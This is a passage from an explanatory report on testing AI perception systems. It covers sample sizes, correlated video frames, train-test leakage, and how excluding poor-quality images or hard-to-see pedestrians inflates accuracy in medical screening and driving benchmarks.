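This is 1.2 per cent of the 10,000 scenes. Statisticians call the method the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Every case must have a selection probability above zero (*Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, 2026). The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it averages out to the true total over many repeated draws. *DeepSample* (2024) applies estimators of this kind to neural networks. One technique it covers, DeepEST, is designed to find many failures and estimate accuracy from the same sample.

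Weighting cannot correct for a slice with no test cases. The slice's share of the test is zero, so calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no results to weight. Wiesbrock therefore makes the correction conditional on test data for every situation with more than a negligible probability. A rare empty slice has little effect on the average. If the campus shuttle meets 0.1 per cent of its pedestrians in fog, fog can shift its overall recall by at most 0.1 percentage points, but without test cases, the recall in fog could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

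Weights also fail if the cases inside a slice differ from those in operation. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) states formally that weighting requires average performance under any given condition to be the same in the test as in the target environment. If every dog in the test is sitting still, giving dogs more weight does not test the system on running dogs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the same limit for software that makes predictions about its users. Weights can correct for a different mix of users, but not for a change in the recorded activity of otherwise similar users.

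Wiesbrock proposes to keep dividing the slices until the failure rate is probably uniform within each one, but concedes that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. Finer slices also contain fewer cases, and a score based on a handful of cases is unreliable. In the test by Herd and colleagues, a truck in fog at night appeared only once and the detector missed it, so the recall for that slice was 0 per cent.

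### How many cases are enough

The same score can pass or fail depending on the number of cases. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a system that must show accuracy above 90 per cent. If it gets 94 of 100 cases right, it does not pass, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would do at least this well 11.7 per cent of the time. If it gets 188 of 200 right, also 94 per cent, that chance is 3.2 per cent, below the usual limit of 5 per cent, so it passes.

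Safety targets are stricter, and the simplest rule for them applies to a test without any failures. A system with a true failure rate of p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that a system right at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of this:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a limit of one failure in a hundred, the rule gives 299 cases, as Patel and Jung (2026) calculate in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. For one in a thousand, it gives 2,995. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule to one in a billion and gets roughly three billion runs. The result's "95 per cent confidence" means that a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit passes the test at most 5 per cent of the time, not that a system that passes has a 95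 per cent chance of meeting the target.

Each failure that testers observe raises the number of cases they need. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing with 90 per cent confidence that a failure rate is at most 5 per cent takes 45 cases if testers observe no failures, 77 if they observe one, 105 for two and 132 for three.

A rule that tolerates no failures will also reject many good systems. A system that fails once in 2,000 cases, half as often as a limit of one in a thousand allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure. Wiesbrock gives an end-of-test rule that limits both kinds of mistake. If p₀ is the highest permitted failure rate and p is the lower rate that the developer expects, the test needs

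n ≥ (z_α × √(p(1 − p)) + z_β × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

cases. The values z_α and z_β come from the normal distribution. Both are 1.645 if testers accept a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the good system and a 5 per cent risk of approving one at the limit. For p₀ = 0.001 and p = 0.0005, the rule requires about 31,500 cases, ten times as many as before.

Testers must fix the number of cases in advance. Otherwise they could keep testing until they get 2,995 cases in a row without a failure, which eventually happens even if the system's failure rate is somewhat over the limit. Testers who want to look at results along the way need a different kind of test. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a way to convert any fixed-size test into one that remains valid whenever testers stop. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports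 a simulation of a related method, using 8,000 series of 500 trials with the success rate set exactly at the limit. Although the method could approve a series at any point, its worst variant wrongly approved 4.7 per cent of the series, within the permitted 5 per cent.

### When every slice has to pass

A system can meet its target on average while one group of people bears most of the risk. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in a hundred million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in a hundred million, so with equal numbers of each, the average is about one in a hundred million. Wiesbrock therefore wants the test to prove that the system meets the target for each group separately. Patel and Jung point out that separate targets have another advantage, because a system that meets its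 limit in every condition also meets it under any mix of conditions, provided that the cases within each condition resemble those in operation.

Testing each combination of conditions separately takes many cases. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as rain and darkness, produce 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or slices. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand in every slice, testers need 32 × 2,995 = 95,840 cases without a failure. If they spread only 2,995 cases evenly, each slice gets about 94, which is enough to show a failure rate below about 3 per cent. Even a system with one-tenth of the allowed failure rate would get through all 95,840 cases without a failure only about once in 14,500 attempts. A realistic plan therefore has to allow some failures and add cases to make up for them.

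Testing 32 slices also creates 32 chances of a wrong approval. If every slice were exactly at the limit, the probability that at least one would pass would be about 1 − 0.95³² = 81 per cent. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted probability of a wrong approval by the number of tests. Each slice then needs 6,459 cases, or 206,688 in total. Patel and Jung also call for this division when a safety argument relies on several results.

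The correction is necessary if the developer may drop the slices that fail and release the system for the others. If a single failed slice blocks the release, 2,995 cases per slice are enough without the correction, because a slice at or over the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

### Frames from one video

All these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent, and consecutive video frames aren't. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian half a second later, because the picture has hardly changed.

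Pai's example is an aircraft camera system that detects "No Entry" signs at airports. The system examines 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If the detector misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, independently each time, the system overlooks about one sign in 20,000. But if the images are so alike that the detector finds the sign in all of them or in none, the system overlooks one sign in ten. Pai assumes independence when deriving the detector's requirements but rules it out when verifying them.

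Pai also calculates that with 26,393 independent samples, the estimate of the detector's miss rate would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being off by more than 1.2 percentage points. A camera recording ten frames a second produces that many images in 44 minutes, but they may show only a few signs, in which case they would not be independent samples.

Patel and Jung measured how much results depend on whether each frame or each recording counts as a case. They studied detectors that find cars with lidar, a laser scanner, and asked whether a setting that limits false detections in one condition, such as clear weather, still does so in another, such as rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted frames, but only 5 did when they counted recordings. One of their two datasets, the validation part of nuScenes, has 6,019 frames but only 150 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds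 each. For a 1 per cent limit on false detections, they would have needed at least 299 scenes just to choose the setting.

Counting each scene once is usually cautious, because 20 seconds of driving contain some new information. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of frames per recording and ρ is the correlation between the results on two frames from the same recording. The nuScenes scenes have about 40 frames each. A correlation of 0 would make them worth 6,019 cases, a correlation of 1 would make them worth 150, and at 0.5 they would be worth about 290. The true number can even be below 150, since several scenes may come from one drive and share its weather.

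If nobody has measured the correlation, testers can still calculate a realistic margin of error by treating each recording as a unit. Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues (2026) do this in *RipBench* for programs that detect dangerous currents off beaches. Their full dataset has 51,011 labelled frames from only 304 videos. To see how much a score varies, they repeatedly draw whole videos at random from the test set and recalculate the score.

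### Keeping training data out of the test

Similar frames can also inflate the score if one is in the training data and another is in the test set. The network may get the test frame right because it has memorised the scene, which will not help it on a new street. If a share L of the test cases has near-copies in the training data, the score is too high by L × (score on near-copies − score on new cases). If L = 0.75, a system that scores 99 per cent on near-copies and 80 per cent on new cases would score about 94 per cent on the test.

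Random splitting can easily produce such a value of L. A random split of *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a dataset of images of data-centre hardware, would leave 75 per cent of test images with a near-duplicate in the training data. Keeping each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split reduces that share to zero. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a widely used archive of time series, found that the test data were not independent of the training data in 41 of 128 datasets. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study of car makers' engineers, one interviewee recalls pooling the images from all vehicles and splitting them at random. The warning signs of leakage mentioned in the interviews included unexpectedly good results in scenarios with little data.

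The training and test sets must not share whatever will be new to the system in service, which for a medical system is usually the patient. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector whose developers first split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 people at random, so the same patients appeared in both sets. The detector performed worse once the developers split the X-rays by patient.

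A vehicle's test data may need to come from different places than its training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 use the same locations for training and testing, and that map-building methods do significantly worse when the locations differ. That drop matters for a car that has to work in unfamiliar towns. A shuttle on a fixed route will pass the same junctions every day, so its test set may include them, as long as the recordings come from different days than the training data.

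Developers can also leak information without copying an image. If they repeatedly adjust the network based on results from the same test, they gradually fit it to those cases. Schweighofer and colleagues would therefore not let the development team inspect the test data.

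## Leaving out poor-quality images in medical evaluations

To measure how much worse a system does on excluded cases, researchers need the correct answers for those cases. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because a doctor can often examine the same patient another way when the first image is unusable.

### Diabetic eye screening in ten Danish practices

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if not treated in time, so people with diabetes should have their eyes photographed regularly. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov et al., 2026) tested whether general practice staff could do this with the help of software.

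Staff at ten practices in northern Denmark photographed patients' eyes without using drops to widen the pupils. The program RetinaLyze searched each image for red spots and reported green for none, yellow for a few, red for more than three, and grey if the image was too poor to analyse. About six weeks later, 183 of the patients went to an eye clinic, where specialists used drops and took new photographs. Two ophthalmologists graded these without knowing the program's results, so the reference diagnosis did not depend on the quality of the first photograph.

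Two other specialists rated the practices' photographs as gradable or ungradable. Krogh and colleagues then calculated the program's results with all 336 images, each showing one eye, and again without the 62 ungradable ones. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two sets of counts.

| | All 336 images | 274 gradable images | 62 removed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes found | 14 of 19 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 4 |
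| Healthy eyes cleared | 286 of 317 | 230 of 259 | 56 of 58 |
| Sensitivity | 73.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.84 | – |

The whole rise in sensitivity comes from excluding four of the 19 diseased eyes. These four made up 21 per cent of the diseased eyes, and sensitivity on them was 30 points lower than on the rest, so excluding them raised sensitivity by 0.21 × 30 = 6.3 points. If the program had detected disease in three of the four, excluding them would have raised sensitivity by only about one point. If it had detected disease in all four, excluding them would have lowered sensitivity from 84.2 to 80.0 per cent.

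With so few diseased eyes, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are very wide, at 51.2 to 88.2 per cent for all images and 51.9 to 95.7 per cent for the gradable ones. The study shows clearly how excluding poor images changed this score, but it can't establish how much such images reduce the program's sensitivity in general.

Specificity fell slightly because the program cleared nearly all the healthy eyes in the ungradable images. A plausible explanation is that blur hides red spots of every kind, so a program that counts them clears more eyes, whether or not they are healthy.

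The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When a test gives only a yes-or-no result, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, as both values do here. The rise from 0.82 to 0.84 is therefore not separate evidence of an improvement.

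### Who decides that an image is poor

The two specialists who rated image quality agreed on 89.2 per cent of the images. That sounds high, but most of the images were good, so two people rating them at random in the same proportions would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Krogh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.53, which implies that about 77 per cent agreement would be expected by chance.

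An image counted as ungradable whenever the two specialists disagreed about whether it could be graded. They disagreed on 10.8 per cent of the images, and 18.6 per cent were counted as ungradable, so for more than half of the ungradable images, one specialist had considered the image good enough to grade. The removed images included only four diseased eyes, so a different rule for disagreements could easily have changed the result.

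The program did not report any image as too poor. Practice staff had learned to check the images themselves, but the camera showed each one for only two seconds unless they reopened it, and some relied on the program. Krogh and colleagues present the second analysis as a simulation of future screening in which something filters out poor images. The 80.0 per cent does not describe the system that the ten practices used.

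Such a filter would also create extra work. Removing the 62 images left 20 of the 183 patients without any image, and they would need new photographs or a referral to a specialist. If the practices referred every ungradable eye, they would catch 16 of the 19 diseased eyes (84.2 per cent). But they would also refer 87 of the 317 healthy eyes instead of 31, and specificity would fall to 72.6 per cent. Neither of the two published analyses includes these extra referrals.

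### Why poor images contain more disease

A retinal image can be poor because the camera lens was dirty or the patient moved, but also because the eye is diseased. A cataract clouds the eye's lens, through which the camera has to photograph the retina, and bleeding into the gel that fills the eye also blocks the view. A patient with a damaged retina may struggle to keep looking at the target. Removing poor images therefore removes sick patients more often than healthy ones. Such an exclusion is informative, meaning that the absence of a case is evidence about its true state.

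Li, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data*, provide the clearest numbers. They used wide-angle photographs of the retina and called an image poor if, for example, more than a third of the retina was hidden. They ran programs for three groups of eye conditions on good images, poor images and both together, using data from two Chinese hospitals. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

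| Condition and hospital | Poor images among all images | Poor images among diseased ones | Sensitivity, good images | Sensitivity, poor images | Sensitivity, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma damage, Zhongshan | 16% | 21% | 98.1% | 52.2% | 88.6% |
| Retinal deposits, Zhongshan | 16% | 21% | 94.9% | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| Thin or torn retina, Xudong | 11% | 22% | 96.2% | 53.3% | 86.6% |
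| Glaucoma damage, Xudong | 11% | 19% | 98.0% | 58.1% | 90.3% |
| Retinal deposits, Xudong | 11% | 29% | 95.8% | 59.0% | 85.1% |

In the last row, poor images make up 11 per cent of all images but 29 per cent of those with disease. Sensitivity is 36.8 points lower on poor images than on good ones, so leaving them out raises overall sensitivity by 0.29 × 36.8 = 10.7 points. If disease had been equally common in good and poor images, leaving out the poor ones would have raised it by only about 4 points.

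Li and colleagues conclude that their automatic filter for poor images significantly improves the diagnostic programs in real-world settings. But the filter only removed difficult images and left the programs unchanged. Li and colleagues also recommend retaking poor images and sending the patient to an ophthalmologist if the second attempt fails. With that follow-up, the filter could help patients, but the benefit would come as much from the ophthalmologist's examination as from the software.

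*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested a smartphone-based system in the general outpatient department of a hospital in Liberia. The system found 10 of the 11 people with retinopathy serious enough for referral and cleared 1,183 of the 1,187 others. Those figures cover only people with at least one gradable eye, which leaves out about a quarter of the 1,589 adults. Of those left out, 232 had eye conditions that prevented a usable photograph, mostly dense cataract, and another 159 had no gradable eye.

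The people most in need of the test were the most likely to have no gradable eye. Among the 80 people in the final group who already knew they had diabetes, 28 (35 per cent) had no gradable eye, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Eight of the 52 with a gradable eye had referable disease. If the disease was as common among the other 28, about four more cases were missed because of poor images.

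A clinic examination found one such case. Counting it as missed would lower sensitivity from 10 of 11 to 10 of 12, or 83 per cent. Sam and colleagues referred people for further examination where necessary and did not treat ungradable images as healthy. But only 218 of the 739 people referred for any reason came to the clinic, so nobody knows how many cases went undetected. Sam and colleagues also warn that their figures do not describe the complete screening process.

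Excluding images can hide false alarms as well as missed disease. *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* (Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at an eye hospital in Mexico City. The program tested looks for signs of glaucoma by measuring the hollow in the head of the optic nerve. It rejected the images of 38.4 per cent of the 435 patients. Three experts could not provide a reference measurement for 21.4 per cent.

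According to the doctors who saw the patients in person, 10.0 per cent of those without a reference measurement had a detached retina, compared with 1.2 per cent of the others. For bleeding inside the eye the figures were 7.5 and 1.5 per cent, and for cataract 9.2 and 7.2 per cent.

Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues then switched off the program's quality check and scored its answers wherever a reference measurement existed. Sensitivity was almost the same for patients with sufficient and insufficient images, at 67.4 and 66.7 per cent, but specificity was lower for those with insufficient images, at 80.3 per cent compared with 91.0. The study's figures imply that a little over a quarter of the patients with insufficient images were suspected glaucoma cases, compared with just under a fifth of the rest. Nobody could score the program on patients without a reference measurement, who had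 the most retinal detachment and bleeding.

### Separating the defect from the disease

Comparing a system's performance on good images of some patients and poor images of others cannot separate the effect of blur from differences between the patients. A cloudy image may come from an older patient with several eye diseases, whose condition might be hard to recognise even in a sharp image.

One partial remedy is to put equal numbers of each diagnosis in both groups. *DeepMonitoring* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for smartphone photographs of the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The program had to distinguish keratitis (an inflamed cornea), other abnormalities and healthy corneas. The test used 300 good and 300 poor images, with 100 of each diagnosis in each set. The AUC for keratitis was 0.973 on the good images and 0.849 on the poor ones. For healthy corneas it fell from 0.975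 to 0.644.

The poor-quality images included 60 with each of five defects. Accuracy was 68.3 per cent for overexposed images, 60.0 per cent for underexposed images, 56.7 per cent for out-of-focus images, 48.3 per cent when the cornea was not facing the camera and 40.0 per cent when the eyelids covered too much of the cornea. Random guessing among the three diagnoses would be 33 per cent accurate. "Poor quality" is therefore too broad for a slice, because the system would score much higher on a test with many overexposed images than on one with many half-closed eyes.

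The researchers chose equal numbers, so the results would describe everyday use only after reweighting by how often each defect and disease occurs in photographs that patients take.

A stricter comparison uses images of different quality from the same patients. *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia* does this for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. One of its test sets contains matched images of high, moderate and low quality from 122 patients. The images differ in factors the doctor controls, such as how well the lining has been cleaned and how far the gullet is expanded. Since the patients are the same at each quality level, differences in disease cannot explain a difference in the score.

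That work aimed to improve the system's performance on poor images rather than remove them. The developers used more varied training data, among other changes, and the new version did better than the old one on all three test sets. On a separate set of 428 videos, sensitivity rose from 87 to 96 per cent while specificity hardly changed. *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence* similarly compares a system trained only on experts' high-quality images with one trained to cope with worse conditions. Neither comparison would have been possible if the testers had deleted the poor images first.

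### Filters that let poor images through

A developer can justify scoring only good images if the product rejects the rest. The Danish program had a grey warning for poor images but never used it. Two other evaluations found a similar gap between what experts rejected and what the software rejected.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compared software and human assessments of image quality in an Indian screening programme. The human graders considered 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. The software rejected only four of the 50, none with a cataract, and would have given a diagnosis for the other 46.

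The second example comes from brain surgery, where surgeons removing a suspected recurrent tumour need to know quickly whether tissue is tumour or damage from earlier treatment. A laser microscope can produce an image of fresh tissue within minutes, and a program then classifies the image. *Performance of intraoperative artificial intelligence-assisted label-free stimulated Raman histology* (Fürtjes, Al Shughri and colleagues, 2026) reports on 382 such images collected at two German hospitals. Two neuropathologists classed 120 of them as low quality, and the researchers left these out of the accuracy figures.

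On the remaining 262 images, the program correctly classified 185 of 187 tumour samples and 53 of 75 non-tumour samples, for an accuracy of 90.8 per cent. Its own quality check requires at least 39 usable patches in an image, but 110 of the 120 low-quality images passed. In an operating theatre, the surgeon would therefore have received an answer for 372 images. The program answered 238 correctly, but nobody scored its answers for the 110 low-quality images. Its accuracy on all 372 could be between 64 and 94 per cent.

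Fürtjes and colleagues excluded the low-quality images because the neuropathologists could not make a reliable diagnosis from them. The laboratory diagnosis of the patient's tissue can partly substitute for theirs, but a small sample may contain no tumour even if the patient has one. In Denmark, by contrast, the second photograph showed the same eye. A study that takes its reference diagnosis from the same image the program uses can rarely measure the effect of excluding that image.

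Fürtjes and colleagues also tried a stricter check that rejects an image if more than 21.6 per cent of its patches are poor. It would have rejected 84 of the 120 low-quality images, but also 61 of the 262 good ones. They chose the limit using the same images, so it may work less well on new ones.

When a product includes an image-quality filter, a test can include the filter's decisions. *The development and ex vivo evaluation of a computer-aided quality control system* describes such a filter for Barrett's oesophagus. The filter removed 640 of 1,513 test images (42 per cent). Sensitivity rose from 82.2 to 89.9 per cent, and specificity stayed at 74.7 per cent.

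The removed images included 442 that showed neoplasia, the abnormal growth that the system is meant to find. During an examination, a doctor could respond to a rejected image by cleaning the lining and trying again. The figure of 89.9 per cent does not account for whether that second attempt succeeds, so it applies only to the images that the filter accepts, not to the whole examination.

### Exclusions with no visible effect

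Kusunose, Hirata and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning to predict elevated pulmonary artery pressure*, found no significant difference in performance when they removed poor images. Their program used chest X-rays to predict high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which doctors had measured directly with a catheter. The AUC was 0.69 with all 900 patients, 0.72 after they removed 67 poor images, and 0.66 after they also removed 85 images showing wires, pacemakers or other artificial objects.

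This is weak evidence that excluding poor images is harmless. Kusunose and colleagues trained and tested a new model on each version of the dataset, so the exclusions changed the training data as well as the test data. A model trained without poor images might do better on good ones, or it might do worse because it has fewer examples. Either effect could hide a change caused by removing poor images from the test set.

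The study was also too small to detect a moderate effect. The reported spread around each AUC was 0.05 to 0.07. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.72 on the good images and guesses on the 67 poor ones. If poor images are equally common among ill and healthy patients, about 14 per cent of all pairs of an ill and a healthy patient include one. The overall AUC would then be 0.86 × 0.72 + 0.14 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69, the value Kusunose and colleagues found. Their result is therefore compatible with a model that only guesses on poor images.

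Some exclusions are too small to matter for the overall score. In *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, only 4 of 1,996 photographs were unusable, all because of cataract.

An exclusion rate can also be small because it counts only the last step at which data were lost. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* reports excluding 104 eyes for poor quality, or 3.0 per cent of those with complete photographs. Before that, the study had lost 99 of its 1,847 eligible patients, who did not complete the photography. If both eyes of these patients are counted, the study lost 302 of 3,694 eyes, or 8.2 per cent.

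Exclusion can begin earlier, at recruitment. Krogh and colleagues accepted only patients aged 70 or younger, partly because other eye conditions make older people harder to photograph. Even within that limit, the patients with ungradable images were older on average. Their analysis of "all images" therefore leaves out many of the patients most likely to have poor ones.

### Cases on which experts disagree

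Two doctors can disagree about the diagnosis even when an image is sharp. Testers then have no agreed answer to check the program's against, and the simplest solution is to drop the case. Krogh and colleagues did this in both of their analyses. The two ophthalmologists disagreed about whether disease was present in 5.2 per cent of the images, which would be about 18, almost as many as the 19 diseased eyes that remained. Krogh and colleagues acknowledge that dropping these images may have made the program look better than it is, and that studies of this kind typically ask another expert to settle disagreements.

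A skin cancer study shows why such cases matter. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of neural network to classify close-up photographs of skin lesions, and tested each image only on networks that had not trained on it. All five kinds misclassified the same 823 images. If each had made the same number of errors at random, they would have been expected to share between zero and three.

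The networks might have failed on the same images because they learned from the same data, rather than because the images were difficult. Cino and colleagues therefore asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to diagnose 190 of the failed images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists were right on 29.6 per cent of the first group and 66.2 per cent of the second. Kappa, which here measures agreement with the correct diagnosis, was 0.08 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the first group.

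Wrong labels are unlikely to explain why these images were difficult. Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of 254 difficult images to their source, and laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. These lesions have a known diagnosis, even though neither the networks nor the experts could reliably see it in the photograph. Some are melanomas. The dermatologists recognised 53 per cent of the melanomas in the difficult group, compared with 90 per cent in the other group.

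A comparison by Cino and colleagues suggests that image quality explains only part of the networks' failures, although they name it as a primary driver. The dermatologists marked 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor, and the researchers removed poor images from the difficult group before comparing the diagnoses. Kappa therefore fell to 0.08 among images that the experts considered good enough to assess. The researchers also left out answers in which a dermatologist expressed uncertainty, so the true difficulty may be even greater. However, they compared the networks' worst failures with images that every network classified correctly, which exaggerates how much the difficult images differ from an ordinary one.

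An automatic blur filter would not solve this problem either. Cino and colleagues tried one that, at one setting, removed 83 per cent of the images that dermatologists had marked as poor, but also 37 per cent of the good ones. Every network got the same 823 images wrong, so removing them all would raise every network's score. But patients with such lesions would still come to the clinic, and a doctor looking at the same photograph would often be unable to correct the program's mistake.

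### How often reviewers find biased selection

In *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022) estimate how common selection problems are in medical AI. They collected reviews published up to the end of 2020 and looked at how the reviewers had rated individual studies. Many reviewers used QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. In one of its four parts, reviewers judge whether the choice of patients could have biased the result, for example through poor sampling or inappropriate exclusions.

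Of 423 studies rated with this checklist, 243 (57.5 per cent) had a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, the worst result of the checklist's four parts. The second worst, at 37.1 per cent, was the part that covers, among other things, whether researchers dropped enrolled patients from the final results.

Reviewers rated 113 studies as high risk and the other 130 as unclear. An unclear rating usually means that the paper did not explain its selection well enough to judge. The ratings also cover problems other than image quality and do not measure how much any problem changed the result, so these percentages do not show that 57.5 per cent of the scores were too high. Jayakumar and colleagues do warn that leaving out blurred or unfocused images can make accuracy look better than it is.

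High-risk ratings were most common for studies of photographic images, which include pictures of the retina, skin and digestive tract. Reviewers rated 35 per cent of these studies as high risk and another 28 per cent as unclear. For studies of scans such as CT and MRI, they rated only 14 per cent as high risk, but 47 per cent as unclear.

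## Which people and objects count in tests of driving perception

The medical studies excluded whole photographs, whereas driving benchmarks usually keep the whole image, which may show dozens of people, and exclude some of those people from the score. Researchers designed these exclusion rules to compare detectors with one another. The rules become a safety problem when someone mistakes the resulting score for the share of pedestrians that a car would miss.

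### Filters by size and visibility

The best-known filter comes from Caltech-USA, a benchmark made from two and a half hours of video recorded from a car in Los Angeles. Its test set has 4,024 frames, and its scoring program can restrict the score to people of a given size or visibility, as Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) explain in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* The usual restriction, called the "reasonable" subset, contains people whose labelled box is at least 50 pixels tall and who are at most 35 per cent hidden. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) adopted the same limits for a newer dataset of 5,000 street images from 27 cities.

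A detector is not penalised for missing a person outside the evaluated subset or for drawing a box around them. CityPersons counts only people who are walking, running or standing as pedestrians, so it treats cyclists, people sitting down and people in unusual postures this way whatever their size. These groups make up about 17 per cent of its 35,016 labelled people. The annotators also marked 13,172 regions to ignore. Some contain posters, statues or reflections, but such regions can also contain groups of real people whose members the annotators could not tell apart.

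KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, two widely used collections of driving scenes, grade objects by difficulty. KITTI's easy level counts only unobstructed objects at least 40 pixels tall, with no more than 15 per cent of the object outside the picture. The moderate and hard levels lower the minimum height to 25 pixels and allow more of the object to be hidden. Objects shorter than 25 pixels do not count at any level. Waymo grades objects by the number of laser points on them. Level 1 contains objects with more than five points, and level 2 adds objects with one to five points and objects that annotators marked as hard. Objects with no laser points do not count.

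Such limits make sense in research because labels for tiny or mostly hidden figures are less reliable, and a detector should not be penalized for an annotator's guess. But the excluded people can still be visible. In a 2016 study, Zhang and colleagues asked experts to mark pedestrians in Caltech frames shown in random order, without the rest of the video. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the experts did far better than the best detectors of the time on every subset the study compared.

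### How much the filter changes the score

Pedestrian benchmarks usually report a log-average miss rate. A detector attaches a confidence value to every box, and testers decide how much confidence a box needs before it counts. A lower threshold finds more people but produces more false alarms. The benchmark therefore measures the miss rate at nine thresholds, which range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image, and combines the nine rates:

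log-average miss rate = exp((ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9)

A score of 8.7 per cent is thus an average over several settings, not the share of people the detector would miss at the one setting a car would use.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025), written in 2022, lists the CityPersons scores that other researchers had published by then. The table gives five of them. "Heavily hidden" means that less than 65 per cent of the person is visible.

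| Detector | Reasonable subset | Heavily hidden people |
|---|---|---|
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 8.8% | 43.9% |
| APD (2020) | 8.8% | 46.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN (2018) | 9.2% | 36.9% |
| CSP (2019) | 11.0% | 49.3% |

F2DNet and BGCNet score almost the same on the reasonable subset but differ by 11 points on heavily hidden people. Cascade R-CNN does slightly worse than BGCNet on the reasonable subset but seven points better on hidden people. The survey *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) notes a similar change of ranking in another dataset, EuroCity Persons. A developer therefore cannot use the reasonable score to judge which detector is better at finding a child half hidden by a parked car.

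*CityPersons* estimates that the reasonable subset covers about 56 per cent of the pedestrians. If F2DNet's two scores were ordinary miss rates, its combined rate would be 0.56 × 8.7 + 0.44 × 32.6 ≈ 19 per cent, more than twice the headline figure. The scores are log-averages, which do not combine exactly this way, so 19 per cent is only a rough guide. It also excludes pedestrians under 50 pixels tall, because both columns of the table apply that height limit.

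A person's height in the image affects the miss rate in its own right. One detector that Zhang and colleagues trained for *CityPersons* had a miss rate of 15.4 per cent on people at least 50 pixels tall. The rate was 25.6 per cent on people between 50 and 75 pixels and 7.9 per cent on those of 100 pixels or more, so raising the minimum height from 50 to 100 pixels would have nearly halved the detector's published miss rate. On Caltech, another of their detectors had miss rates of 10.3 per cent on the reasonable subset, 52.0 per cent on people between 30 and 80 pixels tall and 68.3 per cent on heavily hidden people.

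In the 2016 study, Zhang and colleagues examined why detectors struggle to find people who appear small in an image. They sorted the 148 people whom a leading detector missed at a setting that gave one false alarm per ten images, and found that many were small or partly hidden. Small figures in the Caltech video are often blurred or badly exposed, so the researchers checked whether blur or low contrast was associated with low detector confidence. Neither was, and they concluded that the detector had too few pixels to work with. Filtering out blurred figures would therefore not have addressed the cause.

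Researchers have built many detectors since 2022, so the scores in the table are no longer current. Partly hidden people are still a main target of new work. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) compares a new detector with an older baseline. In CityPersons, the differences are clearest for people at the edge of the image or behind obstacles, where the baseline responds weakly or not at all. Minimum size limits also persist in studies that look beyond average scores. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines whether a pedestrian's posture and visibility affect detection, but its 194,909 labelled people are all more than 60 pixels tall.

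### People directly in front of the car

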